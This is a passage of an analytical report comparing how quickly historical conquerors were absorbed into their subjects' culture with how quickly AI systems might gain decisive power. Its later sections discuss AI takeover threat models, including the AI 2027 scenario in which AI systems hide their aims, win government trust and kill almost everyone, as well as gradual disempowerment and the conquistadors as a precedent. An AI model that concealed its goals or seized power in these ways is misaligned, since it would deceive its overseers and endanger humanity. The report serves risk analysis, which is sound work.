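The Mongols in Persia adopted their subjects' religion much sooner. Kublai's brother Hülegü captured Baghdad in 1258 and founded the Ilkhanate, the Mongol state in Persia and Iraq. Thirty-seven years later, in 1295, his great-grandson Ghazan became a Muslim, and the rulers after him were Muslims too. In his 1978 study, Franke explains that this was easy because the Mongols worshipped Heaven, which they called Tengri, as the highest power, and could identify Tengri with the single God of Islam. Chinese religion had no comparable god. Franke suggests that if the Mongols had stayed in Hungary after 1241, they would have become Christians just as easily.

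Ghazan also had political reasons to convert. He was fighting a rival for the throne at the time, and his most important ally, the general Nawruz, was a Muslim. His conversion did not stop him from invading Syria in 1299, though it belonged to the Muslim sultans of Egypt. After 1295, Ilkhans continued to write to European rulers in Mongolian and to stamp the letters with Chinese seals. The Ilkhans' religion had changed within two generations, but their foreign policy and language of diplomacy had changed much less.

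Batu, another grandson of Genghis, founded the state that historians call the Golden Horde on the western steppe in about 1240. His brother Berke, who became khan in 1257, was a Muslim, but several later khans were not. Islam became the settled religion of the state under Özbeg, who ruled from 1313 to 1341. Özbeg's reign began about 73 years after the conquest.

Most of the people on this steppe were Kipchaks, who spoke a Turkic language and herded animals as the Mongols did. The Mongols were few and gradually took up Turkic speech. The Arab scholar al-Umari wrote in about 1340 that the two peoples had intermarried until they seemed to be of one stock. He had never been there and relied on travellers, but the region's later peoples spoke Turkic rather than Mongolian, which supports his account.

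The khans of the Golden Horde also ruled the Russian principalities. They taxed the Russian princes from a distance for about two centuries without adopting their language or Orthodox Christianity. The Mongols evidently took on the culture of the subjects they lived among. On Grousset's theory, the Russians should have had the stronger influence because they had towns, churches and written law.

A seal from Mongol Central Asia shows how mixed the results could be. A khan stamped it on a document in 1348 or 1360. The document is in Mongolian, but the wish on the seal, "may the throne flourish", is in Turkic, written in a script that the lama Phagspa had designed for Kublai. The word "Allah" appears beside it in Arabic letters.

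### The Manchus

The Manchus had 268 years to be absorbed under the Qing dynasty, nearly three times as long as the Mongols had under the Yuan. Ho Ping-ti argued that the Qing dynasty's success depended on sinicisation. In his view, the Manchus could govern hundreds of millions of Chinese because they adopted Confucian government and morals. He also held that their close relations with Mongols and Tibetans did not make them any less Chinese.

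Evelyn Rawski and other historians of the New Qing History school argue instead that the dynasty succeeded because its emperors dealt with each people of the empire in its own terms and kept the Manchus apart as a ruling group. According to Rossabi, they claim that a good deal of Manchu culture, including the language, survived until about 1850. *An Examination of the Ming Empire's Inner Asianness* (2024) notes that these historians think the Qing in some ways escaped the usual assimilation of China's conquerors.

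Ho is most convincing on how the Manchus governed their Chinese subjects. His critics are more convincing on how the Manchus saw themselves, because this small ruling group remained distinct within a very large population for two centuries. Like the Yuan emperors, the Qing emperors played several roles. Kangxi and Qianlong were Chinese emperors and also bodhisattvas, holy beings in Buddhism. This mixture lasted for generations under the Manchus, so partial absorption does not have to lead to complete absorption.

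### Founders inside and outside the Chinese order

Franke noticed that, unlike the Mongols, the founders of earlier foreign dynasties had usually held a Chinese title or a frontier command before they took power. This difference might explain the slow change in China. Aguda, who founded the Jurchen state in 1115, came from a line of commanders whom the Liao had appointed over several generations. The Liao were themselves a foreign dynasty from the steppe, but they used Chinese institutions. When Aguda rebelled against them, he still wanted the things that made a man an emperor in Chinese eyes. An adviser told him to ask the Liao emperor for recognition, and the list of requests included an honorific title, imperial robes, a jade seal, a jade-decorated carriage and 250,000 ounces of silver a year.

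Genghis Khan made no such request. He sent tribute to the Jurchen when they ruled northern China, and they gave him no rank in return. He became ruler of the steppe in 1206 at an assembly of Mongols, under a white banner with nine streamers, and he considered this enough. Franke adds that the Mongols could not have asked for recognition as equals, since they thought no other ruler was their equal. But Franke believes their idea of one ruler for the whole world originally came from China.

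If this difference determined how fast conquerors changed, dynasties whose founders had held posts in the Chinese order should have changed quickly, and the Mongols should have changed slowly everywhere. The table compares the Mongol states with the Jurchen and the Manchus. The signs of change differ in kind, so only large differences between the figures mean much.

| Rulers | Conquest | Sign of change | Years between |
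|---|---|---|---|
| Jurchen in northern China | Capture of the Song capital Kaifeng, 1127 | Emperor Shizong (1161–1189) complains that his soldiers speak only Chinese | 34–62 |
| Mongols in Persia | Capture of Baghdad, 1258 | Ghazan becomes a Muslim, 1295 | 37 |
| Mongols of the Golden Horde | Conquest of the western steppe, about 1240 | Özbeg, who establishes Islam, becomes khan, 1313 | about 73 |
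| Mongols in China | Capture of Beijing, 1215 | An emperor first makes the Chinese ancestral sacrifice himself, 1309 | 94 |
| Manchus in China | Capture of Beijing, 1644 | Manchus lose much of their culture and language, on Rawski's account, about 1850 | about 200 |

The Jurchen fit Franke's idea well. They took a Chinese-style surname for their imperial family, as the Liao had done, and the Mongol emperors never did. The Manchus don't fit, because Nurhaci, who founded their state, had held Ming titles, yet his people remained distinct for longer than any other group in the table. The Mongols in Persia don't fit either, because they had held no office in the Islamic world before they invaded it, yet they converted within forty years. The way Genghis rose to power also can't explain why his descendants changed at different speeds in different countries, since they all owed their position to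 him. Franke's distinction may help explain why the Mongols were slower than the Jurchen to change in China, but it doesn't work as a general rule.

Religion accounts for more of the difference between the Mongol states. Khans who converted to Islam worshipped a God they could recognise and joined the same community as their subjects. In China they could choose Tibetan Buddhism, which made them sacred rulers but did not bring them much closer to the Confucian officials. The Great Khan also had a special reason to remain Mongol, because his claim to be overlord of Persia and the steppe came from Genghis, and Chinese rites could not strengthen it.

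Privilege probably mattered at least as much. Under the Yuan, a Mongol in China lived under different laws from his Chinese neighbours and had a better chance of high office, so becoming Chinese would have left him worse off. Under the Ming, a Mongol who behaved as a Chinese subject could have a career, and one who did not was under suspicion. The Manchus, by contrast, had a lasting reason to stay apart, because they would have lost their stipends if they left their military order.

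## What surname, language and migration records show about the pace

The date of Ghazan's conversion to Islam shows when one ruler changed, but not how fast the Mongols in Persia changed as a group. To estimate a rate, a researcher needs records kept in much the same form for generations, such as student registers, censuses or birth certificates. The researcher chooses a group by where it started, measures how far it differs from everyone else, and repeats the measurement at regular intervals. If the gap shrinks by about the same proportion each time, the researcher can express the pace as a single half-life. There appears to be no such study of a conquering class's values. The nearest ones measure the conquerors' social position, or the culture of people who did not rule.

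### Norman surnames at Oxford and Cambridge

Clark and Cummins (2014), in *Surnames and social mobility in England, 1170–2012*, used surnames to follow English families over more than eight centuries. Many of the conquerors in Domesday Book already had surnames, usually taken from their home estates in Normandy, and some are still familiar, such as Darcy, Neville, Percy and Talbot. Children inherited these names, so lists of people in high positions can be used to check how well the conquerors' descendants were doing. Clark and Cummins used lists of students at Oxford and Cambridge, which were England's only universities until 1832 and typically admitted about one per cent of those eligible.

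The basic measure is relative representation, a group's share of the students divided by its share of the population. A value of 1 means the group is as common at the universities as in the population. For example, one set of rare surnames made up 8.18 per cent of the students with English surnames in 1860–1889 but 1.15 per cent of the population, giving a value of about 7. By 1980–2009 the value was 1.6.

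This ratio makes the decline look faster than it was, because a small fall in a group's average status greatly reduces how many of its members reach the top one per cent. Clark and Cummins therefore assume that status follows a bell curve and calculate the group average that would produce each ratio. The rare surnames were 0.76 standard deviations above the national average in 1860–1889 and 0.19 above it in 1980–2009. After four generations they still had a quarter of their advantage, although the ratio had fallen nine-tenths of the way to 1.

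In their model, a family's status in the next generation is b times its present status plus a random amount. The random amounts cancel out across a large group, so the group's average advantage shrinks to b times its previous size each generation, which they take to be 30 years. The advantage halves every ln(0.5)/ln(b) generations.

| Surnames | b | Half-life in generations | Half-life in years |
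|---|---|---|---|
| Norman, from Domesday Book | 0.93 | 9.6 | 287 |
| Rich landholders who died in 1236–1299 | 0.90 | 6.6 | 197 |
| Place-based, such as those ending in -ton or -ham | 0.83 | 3.7 | 112 |
| Rare surnames of students in 1800–1829, measured from 1830 | 0.73 | 2.2 | 66 |

These values of b are much higher than the usual correlations between parents and children in income or education, which lie between 0.3 and 0.5 in England. Clark and Cummins attribute the gap to luck, which partly determines any single sign of status. If luck accounts for as much of the variation in schooling as underlying status does, a true b of 0.8 produces a correlation of only 0.4. They also tested their result with wealth, by counting whose estates went through probate, and got a b of 0.78 for the rare surnames. A single value of b fits the university data from 1830 to 2012 almost perfectly, even though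 the state greatly expanded its support for education during that time. This is some evidence for treating a half-life as constant.

The Norman figure is the least reliable of the four. Clark and Cummins suspect that rising families adopted Norman surnames because they sounded distinguished, which would make the old families seem to hold their position longer than they did. Between 1881 and 2002 the place-based surnames lost 20 per cent of their share of the population, but the Norman ones lost only 6 per cent. Clark and Cummins therefore prefer the place-based surnames as a guide to the centuries before 1800. The early data are also thin, with only 107 students listed for 1170–1199, and they had to project the surnames' population shares backwards for the whole period before 1538. Small errors matter a good deal when b is close to 1, since a b of 0.91 gives a half-life of 220 years and one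 of 0.95 gives 405.

Even an exact figure would measure social position, not values. Thomas dates a firmly English aristocracy to about 1200, some 135 years after the conquest. With a half-life of 287 years, the conquerors' descendants would still have had 72 per cent of their original advantage then, and with one of 112 years, 43 per cent. The rich landholders of the thirteenth century, whose surnames mostly came from English estates, lost their advantage almost as slowly as the Normans. The slow decline therefore probably reflects how rich families keep their position more than any lasting division between conquerors and conquered.

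### Names and values among immigrants

In Clark and Cummins's model, a group changes only when children replace their parents. Adults can also change during their lives, and *Do Immigrants Assimilate More Slowly Today than in the Past?* (Abramitzky, Boustan and Eriksson, 2020) measures this using the names that mothers in the United States gave their children. The researchers used names because parents can choose any name they like, whereas intermarriage also depends on who is willing to marry an immigrant. They scored each name from 0 to 100 by comparing how common it was among foreign-born and US-born people, with 50 for a name equally common in both groups. They then compared siblings' names to see how each mother's choices changed over time.

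In the 1920 census, foreign-born mothers who gave birth at 20 chose names with an average score of 55, while US-born mothers of that age averaged 34. At 40 the averages were 45 and 35, so the gap fell from 21 points to 10. In Californian birth certificates from 1989 to 2015, it fell from 24 points to 12. Both results imply that the gap has a half-life of about twenty years. The Californian certificates do not record when a mother arrived, so Abramitzky and colleagues had to use her age as a substitute for her years in the country. US-born mothers' choices hardly changed with age, which suggests that the substitute is fair.

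This measure of names agreed well with other signs of assimilation in the historical data, including fluency in English. But a public name can change without much else changing. When Abramitzky and colleagues counted names such as Roberto and Robert as the same, the shift in modern California was only half as large. They also mention anecdotes about Asian immigrants who put an American name on the birth certificate and use an Asian one at home.

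Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli (2019), in *Culture*, came closer to measuring values. They used answers from 1978 to 2014 in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes, to compare people of British, Irish, German, Italian, Polish, Scandinavian and Mexican origin over four generations. Because the survey did not follow families, they had immigrants born around the start of the twentieth century stand in for the first generation, immigrants' children born about 25 years later for the second, and so on. For each of 24 attitudes, they counted the groups in which at least half of the first generation's difference from the American norm had disappeared.

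Attitudes to cooperation, such as whether most people are fair or trustworthy, changed slowly at first. The difference had halved in 33 per cent of cases by the second generation and in 81 per cent by the fourth. For attitudes to the family, the figures were 43 and 67 per cent. For views on sexual morality and the role of government, the difference had halved in only 43 per cent of cases by the fourth generation, hardly more than by the second. The first and fourth generations were born about 75 years apart, so differences on these two subjects took more than 75 years to halve in most cases.

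These results are rough, partly because the survey includes few first-generation immigrants from some countries. The American norm is an average of fourth-generation descendants from six of the same seven groups, so descendants are partly being compared with their own groups, which makes convergence look faster. But about a fifth of the people in the survey could not name a main country of origin and were left out of the comparison. They may well have been among the most assimilated, in which case leaving them out makes convergence look slower.

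Giavazzi and colleagues think attitudes to cooperation converged most because people who share the majority's attitudes find it easier to work and trade with them. Parents also have stronger reasons to pass on religious and moral views. If this is right, the attitudes that converged fastest may be the least useful for predicting how rulers change, since a ruler who can take what he wants gains less from being on good terms with his subjects.

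### Conversion in Iran and Iraq

The best-known attempt to estimate how fast culture changed under conquerors is about the conquered people. In *Conversion to Islam in the Medieval Period* (1979), the historian Richard Bulliet used medieval Islamic biographical dictionaries, which often list a man's father, grandfather and earlier ancestors. Where Persian names give way to Muslim ones, an ancestor had probably converted. Bulliet estimated the date of conversion by counting back about 34 years per generation. Wasserstein (2012), in *Where have all the converts gone?*, notes that Bulliet had 469 usable genealogies for Iran, from almost six thousand biographies, but only 154 for Muslim Spain, from about seven thousand.

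Arab armies had conquered most of Iran by about 650. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Conversion ii. Of Iranians to Islam* summarises Bulliet's results as showing that few Iranians converted before 750, many did afterwards, and at least 80 per cent were Muslim by about 950. In Iraq, according to *The Long Shadow of Sasanian Christianity*, Bulliet thought that Muslims became a majority only in the 880s, some 250 years after the conquest. In 2005 he accepted that his dates for Iran might be as much as a century too early, because his sources covered towns more fully than the countryside. *When did the Middle East become Muslim?* (Carlson 2018) still calls the process poorly understood.

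Conversion to Islam in Iran started more slowly than a constant half-life would imply. If one-fifth of the population had still not converted after 300 years, a constant half-life would be about 129 years, and 42 per cent would have converted in the first century. Bulliet found that few did. People were probably more willing to convert once they had Muslim neighbours and relatives. If rulers change in the same way, a half-life calculated from centuries of data would exaggerate how much they change in the first few years, which are the years that matter in a fast AI takeover.

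Immigrants and subjects also had reasons to change that rulers usually lack. In an earlier version of their work, *Cultural Assimilation during the Age of Mass Migration*, Abramitzky, Boustan and Eriksson (2016) found that brothers with more foreign names had less schooling, earned less and were more often unemployed. Some Iranian nobles became Muslims to keep their rank and avoid a tax they thought beneath them. In Central Asia the governor Qutayba offered two dirhams, a small sum in silver, to anyone who came to Friday prayers. Conquerors hand out such rewards, and can make it worthwhile for others to join them.

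Campbell, Lee and Elliott (2002), in *Identity construction and reconstruction*, studied household registers from 1749 to 1909 for state farms in Qing Manchuria. Many of the farmers descended from Chinese migrants but belonged to the Manchu banner system, so they could claim to be either Chinese or Manchu. They could express that choice in the names they gave their children and even in their own. Counting Manchu names there would measure which identity people wanted to show, and would be a poor guide to whether the conquerors' own descendants were becoming Chinese.

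For these reasons, the twenty-year half-life for immigrants' names is more likely to be too short for a ruling class than too long. A ruling class could still change faster, because a ruler can convert to another religion and order his court to follow.

### Missing cases

Wasserstein complains that many readers misunderstand Bulliet's percentages, which apply only to the part of the population that eventually converted. On this reading, the 80 per cent for Iran means 80 per cent of eventual converts, whereas Encyclopaedia Iranica treats it as a share of all Iranians. If a quarter of a population never converted, 80 per cent of the eventual converts would be 60 per cent of the people. The difference may be small in Iran, where almost everyone eventually became Muslim, but it could be large in Spain, where nobody knows how many people remained Christian.

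Lists of absorbed conquerors have the same fault. They consist of famous successes, so they can't show how often conquerors fail to change. Someone looking for examples of absorption thinks of the Normans, and has no reason to include the Cumans, who stayed herders to the end, or the Arabs in Iran, where the main religious change was among the subjects. Yet any fair sample of conquerors would include the Arabs. Clark and Cummins avoided this problem by taking their Norman surnames from Domesday Book, without regard to what later became of the families.

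Dynasties that fell before absorption was complete, such as the Yuan, cause a second error. Historians measuring how long absorption takes may leave them out because their absorption has no end date to record. The following eight dynasties are invented.

| Dynasty | Years in power before the outcome | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | Falls before absorption |
| B | 60 | Absorption complete |
| C | 70 | Falls before absorption |
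| D | 90 | Absorption complete |
| E | 100 | Falls before absorption |
| F | 120 | Absorption complete |
| G | 150 | Falls before absorption |
| H | 250 | Falls before absorption |

A historian who counts only B, D and F will find that absorption takes 90 years on average and always happens within 120. The other five dynasties each went a known number of years without completing absorption, and the Kaplan–Meier method uses this information by counting every dynasty for as long as it lasted. Seven dynasties lasted at least 60 years, and one completed absorption in year 60, so an estimated six-sevenths, or 86 per cent, had not been absorbed by then. Five lasted to year 90, and one completed absorption that year, which leaves four-fifths of 86 per cent, or 69 per cent. Three lasted to year 120, and one completed absorption that year, which leaves two-thirds of 69 per cent, or 46 per cent.

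The estimated chance of absorption within 120 years is therefore 54 per cent instead of 100. The estimated time for half of all dynasties to be absorbed rises from 90 years to 120. The data provide no reason to expect that the rest would be absorbed later, since G and H ruled for another 30 and 130 years without being absorbed.

This method assumes that the dynasties that fell were as close to absorption as those that survived. Grousset would have objected that conquerors fell because civilisation had softened them. In that case, many of the fallen dynasties were nearly absorbed, and the corrected estimate makes absorption look too slow. Ho's account of the Qing suggests the opposite error. If adopting Chinese government kept a foreign dynasty in power, those that fell early were often the ones that had changed least, and even the corrected estimate makes absorption look too fast.

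## Forecasts and measurements of how fast AI could gain decisive power

Grousset's fifty years is one of the shorter estimates of how long absorption takes. This report compares absorption time with P, the time AI systems would need to gain decisive power. Nobody can measure P, because no AI system has held such power, but forecasters estimate parts of it from the pace of AI progress and from models of how AI might speed up its own development.

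Most published forecasts estimate when human-level AI will arrive. People can use them to judge how long they have to prepare, but not how fast events will move afterwards. The takeoff that follows could last days or decades. A very capable AI would then need more time to gain control of armies, factories and governments, unless it had begun to gather power while it was still improving. P covers both takeoff and this gathering of power.

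AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected a long wait before AI outperformed people, and many expected very fast change afterwards, so arrival and takeoff need separate estimates. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that the 2,778 respondents gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half thought technological progress was at least as likely as not to become over ten times faster in the five years after that. The length of the wait depended on the question. When the researchers were asked about the full automation of all human occupations, the date was 2116, according to the *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes AI forecasts.

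### Early accounts of takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided takeoffs by length. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He modeled the speed of improvement as the effort put into improving the system divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Once an AI does most of the research on itself, the effort grows with its ability, so progress speeds up unless the difficulty grows as quickly. Bostrom expected that a takeoff, if one happened, would probably be explosive.

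Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued for a more gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, a slightly worse but already very useful AI will have changed the economy. He therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. At 3 per cent annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years, so even this "slow" takeoff would be far faster than anything in economic history. With the 15-year half-life that fits Grousset's account, only 17 per cent of the difference between rulers and ruled would disappear in four years.

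Neither man could test his view, because no AI system in 2014 or 2018 did much AI research. Later forecasters have tried to quantify the feedback that Bostrom described.

### AI that does AI research

Hardware is one limit on takeoff, since chip factories take years to build. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* describes a way around this. If AI systems could do all the research that AI companies do, they might find better software for existing computers. The improved systems would find further improvements, and their abilities could grow enormously before anyone built a new factory.

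Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, and his co-authors use a number, r, to describe whether progress in AI software would speed up. Each time the total research effort spent on the software doubles, its quality doubles r times. If r is above 1, the growing AI workforce more than makes up for ideas becoming harder to find, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is below 1, progress slows down. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a chance of about 60 per cent that such a process would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 per cent that it would fit in more than ten.

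The need for experiments limits how much AI can speed up AI research. Even a thousand brilliant AI researchers would have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. Better software makes more efficient use of that power but doesn't remove the need for it. The AI Futures Project therefore gives most weight to research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Automating only the coding helps less and less, because researchers end up waiting for computers.

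The group's model runs from the automation of coding to an AI that matches the best human researcher, and then to superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all mental work is twice their lead over the median professional. The result depends heavily on how long each doubling of the AI's contribution to research takes relative to the last. In the group's earlier model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. In the median case of the December 2025 model, it takes 1.2 times as long if only research taste improves.

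If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 19 months with a ratio of 0.7 and 13 years with a ratio of 1.2. New computers and better coding would shorten the longer period, but a modest disagreement about research taste can make the difference between a takeoff of months and one of a decade. The group doesn't know the ratio. In 38 per cent of its simulations the doublings got faster, and 17 per cent were at least as fast as the earlier model.

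Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, also gave his own odds, which allow for things the model leaves out, such as robots that help build computer hardware. He saw a 30 per cent chance of superintelligence within a year of the full automation of coding, and a 60 per cent chance within three years.

### How the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario, in April 2025. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the group knew of no good scenario that followed events all the way through. In *AI 2027*, AI advances from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. The scenario then splits into two endings. In the worse one, AI systems hide their aims, make themselves useful to the American government and help build a robot economy, then kill almost everyone in mid-2030.

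Even in this famously fast story, about two and a half years pass between superintelligence and the killing. The AI probably has decisive power well before it acts, since it waits until nobody can stop it. Not all of its authors thought events would move so quickly. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of them suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

The group has since moved its dates substantially, both later and earlier. In its December 2025 model, with parameters set to their median values, the forecast for an AI that codes better than the best human programmers moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point, partly to correct a programming error in the earlier model. Early in 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*,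 compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later raised this figure to about 75 per cent.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved the forecasts earlier again, shifting Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had changed two assumptions about the time horizon, a measure of how long a skilled person would need for the tasks an AI can complete. He now thought the horizon doubled every 4 months instead of 5.5, and that automated coding would require a horizon of one year of work instead of three.

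In a simplified calculation, going from an eight-hour horizon to three working years, at 2,000 hours a year, takes about 9.6 doublings, or 53 months at the slower rate. Going to one working year takes 8 doublings, or 32 months at the faster rate. The evidence for the faster rate was quite good, but the required horizon was close to a guess. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) accepted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this horizon might not correspond to any finite number, and began using other measures, such as how much AI speeds up programmers.

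METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes a related criticism. A researcher at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that changing one uncertain setting in the AI Futures Model could move its forecast for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The setting governs whether later doublings of the horizon get easier. The simpler model avoids this setting, but it covers only the time until AI can do the research and does not model takeoff.

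### What METR measured at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published a measurement that changed many forecasters' minds. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including results for unreleased models. They relied heavily on an index that combines scores on many tests, and compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth.

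The index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Other reasonable analyses of the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals'.

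This result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate. He thinks the internal models rule out that reading. But outsiders can't check much of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

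METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. This share matters for takeoff because only the part caused by AI can reinforce itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below half. He uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55 times experimental compute raised to the power 0.45. Doubling labour alone therefore makes progress only 46 per cent faster. A company that doubles its labour must also double its experimental compute to double the pace, and Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had strong reason to add that compute once AI had made its researchers more productive.

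*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But Tadepalli's objection is about the computers that run experiments, which are a separate expense from training the final model. His objection is a good one for predicting takeoff, because AI can supply more labour immediately, whereas a company has to buy or build more computers and may not be able to double them every year.

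The AI Futures Project accepted METR's estimate and revised its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They stress that this is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. On Greenblatt's formula, labour would have to rise by a factor of about 2.6 to have the same effect without more computing power.

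All of the forecasters now think that an AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026 below 4 per cent, and they had not yet worked out why the model was wrong. The new forecast deserves attention because it uses better data than the old ones, but the group's central estimate has moved by years in each direction since April 2025, so the group can't yet put a narrow range on P.

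### Why these measurements do not time a takeover

METR's figures describe how fast Anthropic's models are improving, but faster improvement does not mean that AI can run the research by itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its AI systems, but that they cannot yet design and develop their own successors alone.

This evidence bears on how soon takeoff could start and how fast it might run, but not on whether an AI would want power or whether people could stop it. METR itself distinguished speed from danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

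The measurements may also get worse when forecasters need them most, so if takeoff begins, outsiders may learn of it late. The AI Futures Project warned in 2025 that the time-horizon test would become exponentially more expensive, because METR has to pay people to attempt ever longer tasks. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI's research abilities had become harder to measure.

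### What a delay would buy

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next large model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this delays dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff and AI systems can keep looking for better methods during the six weeks, and the next model will benefit from whatever they find.

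A waiting period before new models are used in research would slow the feedback. If a company waited 14 days with each new model throughout takeoff, Lifland expects the full automation of AI research to arrive about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide ranges.

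Such delays could matter a great deal to engineers who need time for a safety test, but they hardly change the comparison with absorption. With a half-life of 15 years, only about 2 per cent of the difference between two groups disappears in five months. Lifland thinks many years of slower development are necessary to make the risks very small, and that this would require an agreement with China.

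### Slower routes to power

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's effects to come much more slowly than its abilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative, will keep improving quickly, and may automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend on people and organisations, who must change how they work before they can make much use of it. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the historical case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it.

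On this view, even a very short takeoff would not necessarily make P short. An AI that invents a better weapon or factory still depends on someone to approve it, pay for it and build it. Rendall and colleagues mention sceptics who make the same point about procurement and production. They also report political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. If he is right, a superintelligent AI would not automatically have decisive power over a nuclear state.

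Kapoor and his co-authors also see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and how well it performs on open-ended ones. METR's evidence can't settle whether this gap will close, because much of it comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica notes. Political persuasion, military planning and running a company are mostly open-ended.

Their argument is strongest where AI needs human permission. It is weaker inside AI companies, where the developers are also the first users and few outsiders have to agree. It also applies less to an AI that breaks the rules, so the slow spread of past technologies, though good evidence about lawful use, is much poorer evidence about a takeover. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a new system, but an AI that steals money or breaks into a computer network does not have to wait for approval.

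Widespread use of AI, even if lawful, could lead to a loss of human control. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI does more of this work at lower cost, each company or country has a reason to replace people before its rivals do. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated industry then has less reason to listen to its voters. This could happen without any AI system planning a coup, and people might agree to every step without wanting the result.

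Kulveit and his colleagues give no timetable. The process could take decades if organisations change as slowly as Kapoor and his co-authors expect, and people might not notice when they could no longer reverse it. The claim that A is much longer than P is weakest in this case, since a fair amount of absorption could happen in two or three decades. However, in their account, the dependence that pushed many conquerors towards their subjects disappears. Norman barons, for example, had to deal with English tenants and courts. Rulers who needed nothing from the ruled might have much less reason to change, even if they had more time.

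### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Kokotajlo's conquistadors are a precedent for turning ability into power, and they were only somewhat better equipped than their enemies. Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, fell in August 1521. Francisco Pizarro began his conquest of the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and soon captured its emperor. In the years after 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Kokotajlo concludes that a modest advantage in technology and cunning can be enough, so an AI might not need fantastic weapons to take over.

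Critics reply that the conquistadors owed much of their success to disease. Smallpox spread through Mexico during Cortés's campaign, and Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. Jared Diamond, in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), argues that such diseases played a large part in the European conquest of the Americas. Kokotajlo at first responded by limiting his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew that limit after reading three history books. He had already pointed out that plague played no role in Albuquerque's success.

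Albuquerque is a weaker example than he appears. He wanted strategic ports rather than whole empires, and he received more support from home than the Spaniards did. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque completed his plan in 1513, but his attack on Aden failed that year, and he did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515. The case shows that a small fleet could dominate trade without the help of an epidemic, but not that a few hundred men could have conquered Mexico without one.

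Local allies are a stronger reason to doubt that a tiny force defeated an empire. For the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so at most about one soldier in eighty was Spanish. Many of the local warriors came from cities that resented Aztec rule, so this was largely a rebellion that Cortés joined and came to lead.

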